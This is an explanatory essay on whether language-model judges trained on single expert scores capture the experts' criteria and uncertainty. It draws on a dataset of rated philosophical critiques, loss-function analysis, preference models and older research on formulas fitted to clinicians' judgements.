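# Whether language models trained on single expert scores represent the experts' reasoning and uncertainty

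## What an expert's score records and what it leaves out

Judge models are language models that score or compare texts. Developers use them to mark essays, check summaries and clinical answers, and give feedback to other models during training, where they are called reward models. Some judge models are trained to predict experts' scores. The expert reads an item and gives it one number, called a single-score label, without recording any reasons or level of confidence. Scoring new items much as the expert would does not alone show that a model represents why the expert chose a number or how sure the expert was.

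LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a dataset of expert-rated arguments from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Each item pairs a position, a text defending some view, with a critique of it. In one item that illustrates the difficulty, the position is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look purely descriptive, and the conclusion follows from them.

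*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes two critiques of this position that look much alike. In both, the critic accepts that the argument is valid but objects that its premises already contain an "ought". One critique places the "ought" in the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other places it in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and the same experts gave that critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

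The experts separate the two because only one is right about where the moral claim enters. Someone who thinks there are no moral obligations can accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in one, since the premise is only about what she thinks. But accepting that all her beliefs are true is a moral commitment, even if the wording is descriptive, because it means agreeing that whenever she thinks somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it.

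Cooper and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4 for a rating without training it on their scores, and it gave the failing critique 0.9. The long assessment it wrote before the rating did not distinguish reporting a belief from endorsing it. A judge model that ranked the two critiques correctly might have detected that difference, or it might have scored the longer text higher, since the good critique is more than three times as long as the bad one.

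### How the experts rate

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that LMCA contained 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings in August 2026. The topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI risk. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. Since there are 2,140 ratings for 1,461 critiques, more than half of the critiques have a rating from only one person.

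Cooper and colleagues describe in detail an earlier version with 951 critiques, about half of them written by language models. Raters work by hand and spend 5 to 15 minutes on a short pair. They aren't shown who or what wrote the critique, but they can often recognize machine-written text. Machine-written critiques are also more often weak, while the long ones that the team wrote are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well on the dataset "in meaningless ways" by picking up such differences. Surface features like these, which predict the label but aren't the expert's reason for it, are called shortcuts.

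Every critique gets seven ratings between 0 and 1:

- **Centrality:** how much it would hurt the position if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes those claims.
- **Correctness:** what proportion of the critique is true, whether or not it matters to the position.
- **Clarity:** how well a careful reader can pin down the meaning.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text contributes nothing.
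- **Single issue:** whether the critique sticks to one point.
- **Overall:** how good the critique is, all things considered.

The overall rating starts from the product of strength and centrality. In the rubric, a product of 0.25 means that someone who had found the position compelling should lose a quarter of their confidence in it. The rater then raises or lowers the rating for insight, clarity, errors and padding. Strength and centrality often trade off, since it can be unclear whether a critique fails to refute something important or succeeds in refuting something minor. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare raters only on the product.

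To find out how far experts agree, the team ran a validation study on the 951-critique version. Four people rated the same 52 critiques, covering 19 positions, and two more rated part of the set. They first rated independently, then debated their differences for 7 to 8 hours in meetings and for some more time in writing. Their instructions were to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument itself, not just because others disagreed.

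The measure of disagreement was a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of ratings, with half the weight on the overall score, so 0 means identical ratings. Before discussion, the raters' disagreement with the average of everyone's final ratings ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards it ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. The figure for GPT-5, the best model at the time, which the team prompted but did not train, was 0.169. The raters' final figures are low partly because each rater's own final scores are included in the average. But Cooper also rechecked most of her ratings before the discussion, without seeing anyone else's, and her disagreement fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She had the best judge models' verdicts available, though she felt that they helped little beyond the rechecking itself. An expert's first score can evidently contain errors that the same expert would correct on a second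 look.

Some of the large early disagreements were substantive, but most arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation. Large gaps on correctness often arose because a rater had misjudged by eye what share of the claims were true. Discussion reduced nearly all the large gaps to 0.3 or less between any two raters. On one critique, the raters agreed closely about its strength but held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct.

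Three disputes remained unresolved. In one, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible. Another concerned the position that the state should force every district to match the country's ethnic proportions, and the critique that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters could not agree how far someone who held the position would already have taken that point into account, and their overall scores range from 0.13 to 0.70. The third dispute depended on an intuition. The position was that lack of money does not make a person unfree, because only active interference can. The critique questioned why someone whose government removed their legs at birth should count as unfree to walk if someone born without legs does not. How persuasive this is depends a good deal on the reader.

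Cooper and colleagues use agreement between experts to estimate how well a perfect judge model could do. The research group Epoch AI, which republishes the results, defines the LMCA score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, times 100. The estimated ceiling is about 85 rather than 100 because the human ratings contain noise that no model could predict. In August 2026 the best models were well below it. The ceiling applies to the overall score, and a model could reach it without representing any of the other six ratings.

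### What disappears when only the overall score remains

Cooper gave two unrelated critiques the same overall score, 0.35. One is the critique about legs and freedom. The other is an objection to the claim that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, lets voters be honest without thinking strategically. The objection is that deciding where to draw the line for "approval" is itself a strategic choice.

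| Rating | Approval voting | Money and freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Overall (Cooper)** | **0.35** | **0.35** |
| Overall (three other raters) | 0.27, 0.29, 0.35 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.78 |

Cooper thinks the voting critique's claims are all true and moderately weaken a point of middling importance. Cooper thinks the freedom critique targets the core of the position but does little to weaken it, and that its claims are mostly false. A model trained on Cooper's overall scores would receive the same target for both critiques.

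A single score therefore loses the expert's reasons first. Even the seven ratings record those reasons only coarsely, and LMCA has few written comments to supplement them, as *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes one attempt to train on its scores, points out. Studies that collected written reasons show that reasons and labels are only loosely related. Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, had crowd workers rate how complete an answer was and explain each rating. In one case, five workers disagreed about whether an answer lacked major or minor information, although several pointed to the same missing sentences. Other workers chose the same label for different reasons.

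The same person can give the same label for different reasons. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) asked the same annotators whether a statement followed from a text and, separately, from a picture. Among the pairs of judgements where the label did not change and the explanations were clear enough to compare, the reason changed in 157 and stayed similar in 234. The study used items where the pattern of disagreement had shifted between text and picture, so the proportion of changed reasons is probably higher than it would be elsewhere. Adding more raters does not recover the reasons. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who reason alike tend to agree on the label, but that agreement on the label is a weaker guide to whether they reasoned alike. A model that learns from labels has to make this less reliable inference from label to reasoning.

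A single score also leaves out the rater's uncertainty. A correctness rating of 0.5 in LMCA can mean that half the statements in a critique are wrong, or that the critique makes one claim and the rater thinks it as likely true as false. The rubric also prescribes 0.5 when the whole critique is too unclear to judge. A low overall score is similarly ambiguous because, when a position has two equally plausible readings, raters have to judge the critique on the reading where it does worst. A critique that refutes one reading can therefore score as badly as one that refutes neither. Raters also found strength hard to rate precisely in the middle of the scale, where differences of less than 0.3 sometimes had no concrete reason behind them. The difference between a rating of 0.01 and one of 0.1 usually did have a concrete reason.

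A dataset shows disagreement among raters only if it includes several ratings of the same item and keeps them separate. The four overall scores for the freedom critique average 0.63, a score none of the four raters gave.

Lastly, a score doesn't record how the rater uses the scale. In educational measurement, a rater's general tendency to score low or high is called "severity". *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows that severity is easy to miss with the usual statistics. Sunkavalli prompted twelve judge models, without training them, to score Brazilian exam essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their severities differed by up to 219 points. Subtracting a constant from every score changes neither the correlation nor the LMCA score. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish,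 2026) proposes statistically estimating rater habits such as severity and removing their effects from human labels before the labels are used.

Correcting scores for a rater's severity is harder when the severity reflects the rater's professional standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI answers about mental health on a five-point scale, and one rater's average was more than half a point below another's. The stricter rater also saw more potential for harm in the same answers and put more weight on cultural context. Correcting for this rater's severity would remove part of a clinical opinion from the scores.

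How much a single score loses also depends on the rater. Some raters let one general impression colour every criterion (the halo effect), so their separate ratings add little. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,600 news summaries that both experts and crowd workers had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowd workers rated the four criteria almost interchangeably, while the experts distinguished between them, so a single score loses more information when the rater is an expert.

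### How a model produces a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To get a score, a developer gives the model a rubric and an item and asks for a number. Haldar and colleagues used a scale of 1 to 5 with two published models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, neither of which they trained on expert scores. They took the model's probabilities for the five digits, rescaled them to add up to 1, and computed the average score that they imply:

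$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot P(s)$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.1 to "3", 0.6 to "4" and 0.3 to "5", its probability-weighted average is 4.2, which Haldar and colleagues round to 4. In this forward-pass rating, the model runs once over the text without writing any reasoning first. Alternatively, the model can write a chain of thought and give the number at the end, as Claude Opus 4 did for Aunt Dahlia.

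Many reward models have an added output layer that turns the model's last internal state directly into one number. Such a model can represent uncertainty internally, but its output doesn't show it. A model that scores by assigning probabilities to digits also outputs a spread. Putting all the probability on "3" and splitting it evenly between "1" and "5" both give an average of 3, though the difference in spread may or may not reflect anything about the item.

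A language model computes a score from text through its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes on. In the version of Gemma 3 that Haldar and colleagues used, each position in the text has a list of 5,376 numbers, which 62 layers update in turn. A wrong score does not show whether the model never formed a correct assessment or formed one and failed to report it. One way to find out is to look for the assessment in the activations.

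The usual tool is a linear probe. A researcher records the activations $h$ for many items, then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ predicts some property, such as an expert's rating for coherence. If the probe also works on items it wasn't fitted to, the activations contain information about the property. The weights also define a direction along which the activations shift as the property increases. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the score changes. In ablation, the researcher removes the direction instead.

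### Decodable, separable, used

Findings about a model's internals fall into three grades. A property is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations, separable if it has a direction distinct from those of other properties, and used if it affects the model's score independently of them.

Decodability is the easiest to establish and to overinterpret. The probe learns from labels the researcher supplies, and it may find information that the model computes for another purpose or never uses. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a probe's result as an upper bound on what the model could use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) erased grammatical information from activations and found that how well a probe could read a property did not predict how much the model relied on it.

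Separability matters because good qualities tend to occur together, so a probe for strength could work well by detecting general quality. LMCA links some qualities by rule, since a critique with zero correctness must have zero strength, and the overall rating is built on strength and centrality. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) sets out a suitable test for grammaticality. The direction should carry over to kinds of grammatical error that the probe never saw, and should not pick up properties that merely accompany grammaticality. For essays, *Activations as Features* (2025) compares the directions for different traits to see whether they are independent. Both studies used published language models that had not been trained on the scores of the experts in question. Applying the test to critiques requires items where the qualities differ, such as a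 critique that is entirely correct but irrelevant.

Showing that a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention, and even a successful intervention may not be enough. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) changed the verdicts of off-the-shelf judge models by editing their activations. They claim only that those activations can influence the verdict, and leave open whether the models relied on the same information before the edits. A large enough edit can change a score by putting the network into a state that no real text would produce. The evidence is stronger when removing the information also changes the score, and stronger still when other qualities stay fixed. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Harding's account of representation similarly requires that the system use the information to do a particular task. A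 model might use information about whether an argument is valid when it writes an essay but not when it gives a score.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" can refer to three different things here. Rater doubt is one expert's own uncertainty about the right score. Rater disagreement is the spread of scores that different experts give the same item. Model uncertainty is the spread or confidence of the model's own output.

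Doubt and disagreement can each occur without the other. Four experts who are all unsure about a critique can all score it 0.5, and four who are all certain can give it four different scores. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats an annotator's confidence as a property of the measurement, and disagreement between annotators as a sign that the item is open to more than one judgement. A model's uncertainty may correlate with the experts' doubt, their disagreement, the model's own tendency to make mistakes, or nothing of interest. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) cites some studies that found an overlap between human disagreement and model uncertainty and others that dispute it. Its own results show no simple correspondence between the two.

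### Same scores, different internal states

Suppose, then, that a model trained on single-score labels gives ordinary new critiques nearly the scores that the expert would. At least four different things could be going on inside it:

- It represents the expert's criteria separately and combines them much as the expert does.
- It represents one general impression of quality, with no separate criteria behind it.
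- It represents the criteria but computes its score from something else.
- It relies on a shortcut, such as length or the style of machine-written text.

A model that relies on the expert's criteria, a general impression or a shortcut can produce the same scores on ordinary items, because the three mostly agree there. Telling them apart requires items or measurements on which they would differ. If the failing Aunt Dahlia critique is padded until it is longer than the good one, a judge model that relies on length should score it higher. A model that relies on general polish might not, so the test would not rule that out. Probes can show that a model has information about the criteria beyond a general impression, but only interventions can show that this information affects the score. A written explanation can be compared with the expert's reasons, but the model may have produced it without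 using whatever determined the score. The model's uncertainty has to be compared with experts' stated confidence or with several independent ratings of the same item, and a single-score label provides neither.

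## What a model could learn from scores alone

The pattern across many single-score labels can carry information that no one label does. How much of it a model can recover depends on the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A few lines of algebra are enough to work out the answer for uncertainty. How much scores reveal about experts' reasons is a harder question, which psychologists were debating decades before language models existed.

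### Averages and spreads

Suppose ten critiques are so alike that a model gives them all the same output $c$, and that their ratings $y_1$ to $y_{10}$ have the average $\bar y$. A common loss for predicting numbers is squared error, which splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_i (y_i-c)^2=\frac{1}{10}\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2+(\bar y-c)^2$$

The model's output $c$ affects only the second part, which is zero when $c$ equals the average. The model is therefore trained to output 0.5 whether the ratings are five of 0.1 and five of 0.9 or ten of 0.5. In the first case, an average squared error of 0.16 remains however long training continues. A developer would notice this by examining the errors, but not from the model's output.

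"Alike" here means alike to the model. If a model fails to distinguish the good Aunt Dahlia critique from the failing one, squared error pulls its score for both towards 0.5, although the experts agreed almost perfectly about each. Cooper and colleagues point out that squared error rewards inaccurate models for staying near the middle. If every human rating were 0 or 1 and a model were right 80% of the time, answering 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0 and 1 would cut its average squared error from 0.20 to 0.16. By this measure, only a few of the frontier models they tested, none of which they had trained on their ratings, beat a constant answer equal to the dataset's average overall score, a bit over 0.3. A middling score can come from a middling critique, from divided experts or from a model that can't distinguish good critiques from bad ones.

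A model that outputs probabilities can do better. Let $q(y)$ be the probability it gives to rating $y$. Log loss is $-\log q(y)$ for the rating that the expert actually gave, so it is large when the model thought that rating unlikely. If the ratings of similar critiques occur with frequencies $p(y)$, the average loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)+\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

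The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. So the best possible output is the true distribution of ratings, which puts half the probability on 0.1 and half on 0.9 in the divided case, and all of it on 0.5 in the other. A model can learn this distribution even from one rating per critique, because the spread shows up across similar critiques. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) also uses log loss, as an evaluation measure, because it penalizes any departure from the full distribution of annotators' labels.

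Developers lose this advantage if they combine the ratings before training. When ten raters divide evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 and the developer averages their scores, the model receives a single label of 0.5, and even with log loss it learns only to put all its probability there. Voting causes similar problems. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), which covers listeners labeling the emotion in a voice, notes that minority answers disappear, that the label no longer shows the margin of the vote, and that ties need some outside rule. The study instead keeps the proportions of five listeners' votes, but doesn't claim that they show exactly how a whole population would answer.

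Rater doubt and rater disagreement can look the same even in proportions. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) observes that averaging several voters' probabilities gives the distribution of labels from one voter drawn at random. Two experts who each waver evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 (rater doubt) therefore produce the same average distribution as two who are certain, one of 0.1 and the other of 0.9 (rater disagreement). The benchmark also stores each voter's probabilities so that researchers can study disagreement separately, but a dataset of single scores contains no comparable information.

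The ideal output under log loss also reflects the model's own uncertainty. A model that can't tell the two Aunt Dahlia critiques apart should put half its probability near 0 and half near 1, which looks like strong disagreement among experts although only the model is uncertain. This part of the spread should shrink as models improve.

If one expert rates everything, no loss function can recover disagreement among experts. The training data would be the same whether all other experts agreed with the scores or half of them objected, so training would produce the same model. LMCA comes close to this, since Cooper rated nearly all of it. A lone rater's scores also reveal little about that rater's doubt. Doubt adds spread only if it makes the rater score similar critiques differently, and an expert who writes 0.5 whenever in doubt adds none. LMCA does contain some pairs of scores by the same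 person for the same critique, because Cooper and colleagues keep the original rating when a rater revises it. But revisions come after a discussion or a second look, so the difference between the two scores mostly measures mistakes that the rater corrected.

### A target whose width the trainers choose

If a model rates by assigning probabilities to digits, training only the probability-weighted average leaves the spread undetermined. To avoid this, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* replaces each expert rating with a bell curve (a Gaussian) over the digits 0 to 9, centred on the rating, and trains the model to match it. The curve was also meant to penalise near misses less than large errors, since expert ratings are themselves uncertain.

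Write $t_y(k)$ for the probability that the curve centred on rating $y$ gives to digit $k$. The loss for one critique is $-\sum_k t_y(k)\log q(k)$. Averaging over the ratings that similar critiques receive, and using the same algebra as before, gives the best output:

$$q^*(k)=\sum_y p(y)\,t_y(k)$$

The model's output is the true distribution of ratings, smoothed by the bell curve. Away from the ends of the scale, its variance is the variance of the ratings plus the square of the curve's width $w$. The trainers choose $w$, so they partly determine how uncertain the model looks.

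The table shows the best outputs in three invented cases, all with an average of 5.

| Digit | Half rated 4, half rated 6; $w=1$ | All rated 5; $w=1$ | All rated 5; $w=1.41$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 (each) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 or 8 (each) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 3 or 7 (each) | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 or 6 (each) | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

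In the first case, the model gives the highest probability to 5, a score nobody gave. Its output is also hard to distinguish from the output in the third case, where the ratings are unanimous and only the curve is wider. Someone who knows $w$ can correct for it by subtracting $w^2$ from the output's variance, which leaves 1 in the first case and 0 in the third.

The correction fails near the ends of the scale, where half of the curve falls outside the scale. If every similar critique is rated 0 and $w$ is 1, the best output has an average of 0.52 and a standard deviation of only 0.67. A perfectly trained model would look more confident about terrible critiques than about mediocre ones, even if the ratings were unanimous for both. Incomplete training also changes the width. Comparing the widths for critiques with similar average scores is therefore safer than interpreting any single width.

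### Comparisons instead of scores

Many reward models learn from comparisons, in which a rater only says which of two answers is better. As Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, note, a rater may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but the model receives one signal without any breakdown. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

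$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If a fraction $p$ of raters prefers A, log loss is smallest when the score gap $r_A-r_B$ equals $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.41 when 60% prefer A and 2.20 when 90% do. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so comparisons can't show whether any answer is good in absolute terms. A small gap could mean that everybody finds the two answers about equally good, or that the raters form two camps with strong opposite preferences. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, 60% becomes 100% and no finite gap minimizes the loss.

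Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, ask whether a model could learn the disagreement as a separate quantity. They start from a model that gives each answer a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Each time somebody judges an answer, its perceived quality is a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and the answer with the higher draw wins:

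$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $z$. They prove that comparisons alone can't determine the means and spreads. As before, adding a constant to all the means leaves the predictions unchanged. So does multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number, because it cancels in the fraction. A model with means and spreads ten times as large predicts the same preferences, so the absolute size of a learned spread is meaningless.

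Their remedy is to add two "anchors", yes-or-no labels for whether an answer's quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Together these amount to grading each answer bad, normal or good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the values for which $\Phi(z_1)=q_1$ and $\Phi(z_2)=q_2$, then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

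With thresholds at 0 and 1, if 69% of judgements place an answer above the low threshold and 31% above the high one, its mean is 0.5 and its spread is about 1. With 98% and 2%, the mean is still 0.5 but the spread is only about 0.25. Solving for two unknowns, the mean and the spread, requires two thresholds. The solution also depends on the assumption that judgements follow a bell curve. If raters divide into one group near 0.1 and another near 0.9, the model still fits a single wide bell curve centred between them.

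Fang and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama 3 trained on four datasets of comparisons with several votes each, not on single expert scores. In a simulation where the true values were known, the version with anchors recovered both means and spreads, while models trained only on comparisons did not. On real comparisons, the means and spreads learned without anchors were strongly correlated, and adding anchors weakened that correlation. Anchors usually improved accuracy too. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on one of the datasets, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, 73.2% with spreads but no anchors, and 78.4% to 82.1% with anchors. On a second benchmark, however, the same Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3%, while one of the versions with anchors scored 58.2%.

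These results support the theorem better than they support the idea that the learned spread measures human disagreement. To make the anchors in their experiments, Fang and colleagues scored each answer with an existing reward model or a judge model and cut the scores at two thresholds. Differences between people therefore entered only through the comparisons. They also found that a reward model picked better answers, as judged by a separate reward model, when they subtracted a multiple of the spread from the mean. That is useful, but one would also expect it if the spread measured where the reward model is unreliable.

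Ratings on a fixed scale don't need anchors, because a rating of 0.35 already places a critique above or below every threshold. In this respect single scores contain more information than comparisons, and a developer who converts them into pairs loses the extra information.

### Two critiques with the same product

In LMCA, the overall rating starts from the product of centrality and strength. A critique with a centrality of 1.0 and a strength of 0.35 attacks the position's central claim but weakens it only a little, while one with a centrality of 0.35 and a strength of 1.0 completely refutes a side issue. Both products are 0.35, so a score that depends only on the product is the same for both. A model trained on such scores could represent centrality and strength and multiply them. It could also estimate directly how much confidence a believer should lose, without representing either. It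 could even multiply two other quantities with the same product, such as centrality times the square root of strength, and the square root of strength. All these models would give the same scores, so no number of scores can distinguish them.

Experts who give the same overall score don't always agree on centrality and strength. In the ratings by Cooper and colleagues, Cooper and another rater both gave the critique of approval voting 0.35 overall, but Cooper gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while the other rater gave it 0.34 and 0.94. When experts differ like this, a model trained only on the overall score has no single correct breakdown to learn.

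If the training set contains central and peripheral critiques, with strong and weak examples of each, a model can't predict the scores well without responding to whatever in the text makes a critique central and whatever makes it strong. It doesn't have to represent the two qualities separately, though. And if central critiques in the training set are nearly always strong, the model can predict the scores almost as well from just one of these qualities. Scores constrain the number a model gives to texts like those in the training set, but not how it computes that number or what it gives for unusual texts.

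### Formulas that imitate clinicians

Psychologists faced the same problem with much simpler models. In the 1950s, researchers began fitting formulas to the judgements of clinicians, who read a patient's test results and gave a single rating. The formula was usually a weighted sum of the test results, with weights chosen to match one clinician's ratings as closely as possible, so it was in effect a model trained on a single expert's scores.

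Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, argued that even a formula that predicted every rating perfectly would not reveal the clinician's mental process. His example was a judge whose ratings fit $\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}$. For positive $X$ and $Y$ this equals $X+Y$, so the ratings can't show which one the judge computes. Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, CaCO₃, but different crystal structures, which optical tests can distinguish. Similarly, a formula for a clinician's ratings can be correct and useful for prediction without showing the structure of the clinician's reasoning.

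Hoffman's data illustrate how a formula can predict a judge's ratings well without matching the judge's explanation of them. Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then divided 100 points among the nine according to how much they thought each had mattered. A weighted sum correlated at 0.95 with the first judge's ratings and at 0.83 with the second's, but its weights matched the second judge's division of points closely and the first judge's less well. Another participant, "Psychologist D", rated people's sociability and described a method in which some traits counted only in pairs and only when both were extreme. A formula Hoffman built from this description correlated at 0.88 with D's ratings, while a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. Perhaps D's method was simpler than D believed, or perhaps the weighted sum approximated it well. We can't tell which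 from the ratings. These few cases don't show how common such mismatches are, but they suggest caution about assuming that experts' stated reasons accurately describe how they reached their scores.

The formulas could outperform the people they imitated. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 861 personality-test profiles. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings without using the actual diagnoses. Judged against those diagnoses, 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, 72% still were. The margins were small, with an average correlation of 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. Goldberg attributed the improvement to consistency,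 since people get tired, bored and distracted, while a formula always treats the same profile the same way. Fitting averages out the random errors and keeps how the psychologist usually weighs the test scores. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also removes such errors, and a formula fitted to that average was no more accurate than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35).

Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that weighted sums with random weights also beat human judges. If so, the formulas' success does not show that they had captured the experts' expertise. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reported the comparison for five studies. He chose the sign of each weight in advance, so that a better test result always raised the total, and drew its size at random. The table gives average correlations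 with the true outcome.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

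Equal weights did better than the judges' own weights every time, because different weightings tend to give similar results. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ still correlate at 0.80, and more if $X$ and $Y$ tend to rise together. A formula can therefore predict well with quite wrong weights, or even with the wrong structure. In the ellipse study, the experimenters computed each value by multiplying size, shape and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. A simple sum still correlated with these values at 0.97.

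*Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed the psychologists' ratings from Goldberg's study and found that formulas that accounted for how much a patient's results varied within a profile fitted the ratings better than weighted sums did. The remaining patterns made psychological sense. So a formula could beat an expert while leaving out a systematic, identifiable part of how the expert judged.

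The comparison with language models is limited because, as Dawes stresses, people had already done the hard part of deciding what to look for and turning it into numbers. He cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall rating did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that used the coded features did. A language model trained only on the severity ratings would have been given the part of the doctors' judgement that did not predict survival. However, a language model starts from the text of a critique, not from ratings of its strength and centrality. It has to find something in the text that predicts the score, and if the critiques are varied, a crude substitute for the expert's criteria may be hard to find. Whether the model finds the criteria themselves depends on what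 it has already learned to detect.

### What a pretrained model brings with it

The best reply to the paramorphic argument is that a language model, unlike a formula whose weights haven't been fitted, has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text before anyone trains it on scores. That text includes many arguments and replies to them. People often write that an objection is true but beside the point, or that it would be devastating if it were true. A model that predicts such sentences well has probably learned to distinguish whether an objection is true from how much it would matter if it were. Training on scores may then only select a way of evaluating that the model already has.

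A rough calculation supports this. A rating with two decimal places carries at most about 6.6 bits of information, so 300 ratings carry at most about 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. That is about two sentences of plain text, far too little to teach anyone to assess arguments in ethics or decision theory from scratch. If a model trained on a few hundred ratings judges new critiques well, most of the ability must have come from somewhere else. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* draws a similar conclusion, that the ability was largely there and needed eliciting, from an experiment in which a fairly small number of ratings produced a much better judge.

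Selection doesn't remove the ambiguity, however. Suppose that pretraining makes a model more or less inclined towards two ways of evaluating, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and that training on the scores $D$ works like updating on evidence:

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid D)}{P(h_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid h_1)}{P(D\mid h_2)}$$

If both explain the scores equally well, the last fraction is 1, so pretraining alone determines which one is favored. Real training only loosely resembles this kind of updating, but it too will tend to end up with a way of evaluating that fits the scores and was easy to reach from where the model started. That might be something like the expert's criteria or a general sense of quality. Cooper and colleagues note that the text used in pretraining presumably contains both good and bad conceptual reasoning, and a few hundred scores could just as easily teach a model to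 stop rewarding fluent prose.

The same reply applies to uncertainty. One expert's scores contain no information about other experts, but a pretrained model may have learned roughly which questions people disagree about. If its output has a wider spread on those questions, the extra spread came from pretraining. Training on one consistent rater's scores might even remove that spread, since log loss rewards the model for predicting that rater alone.

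If training selects criteria the model already has, it should need few examples, and its gains should survive changes of topic, wording and language. Probes should find these criteria both before and after training, and training should mainly change how much they affect the score. As the model's scores get closer to the expert's, the reasons it gives should too, even though it wasn't trained on reasons. The spread of its scores might follow disagreement among experts that is absent from the training data. The score it gives a text should fall when someone inserts a flaw the expert would care about, even if the text reads as well as before.

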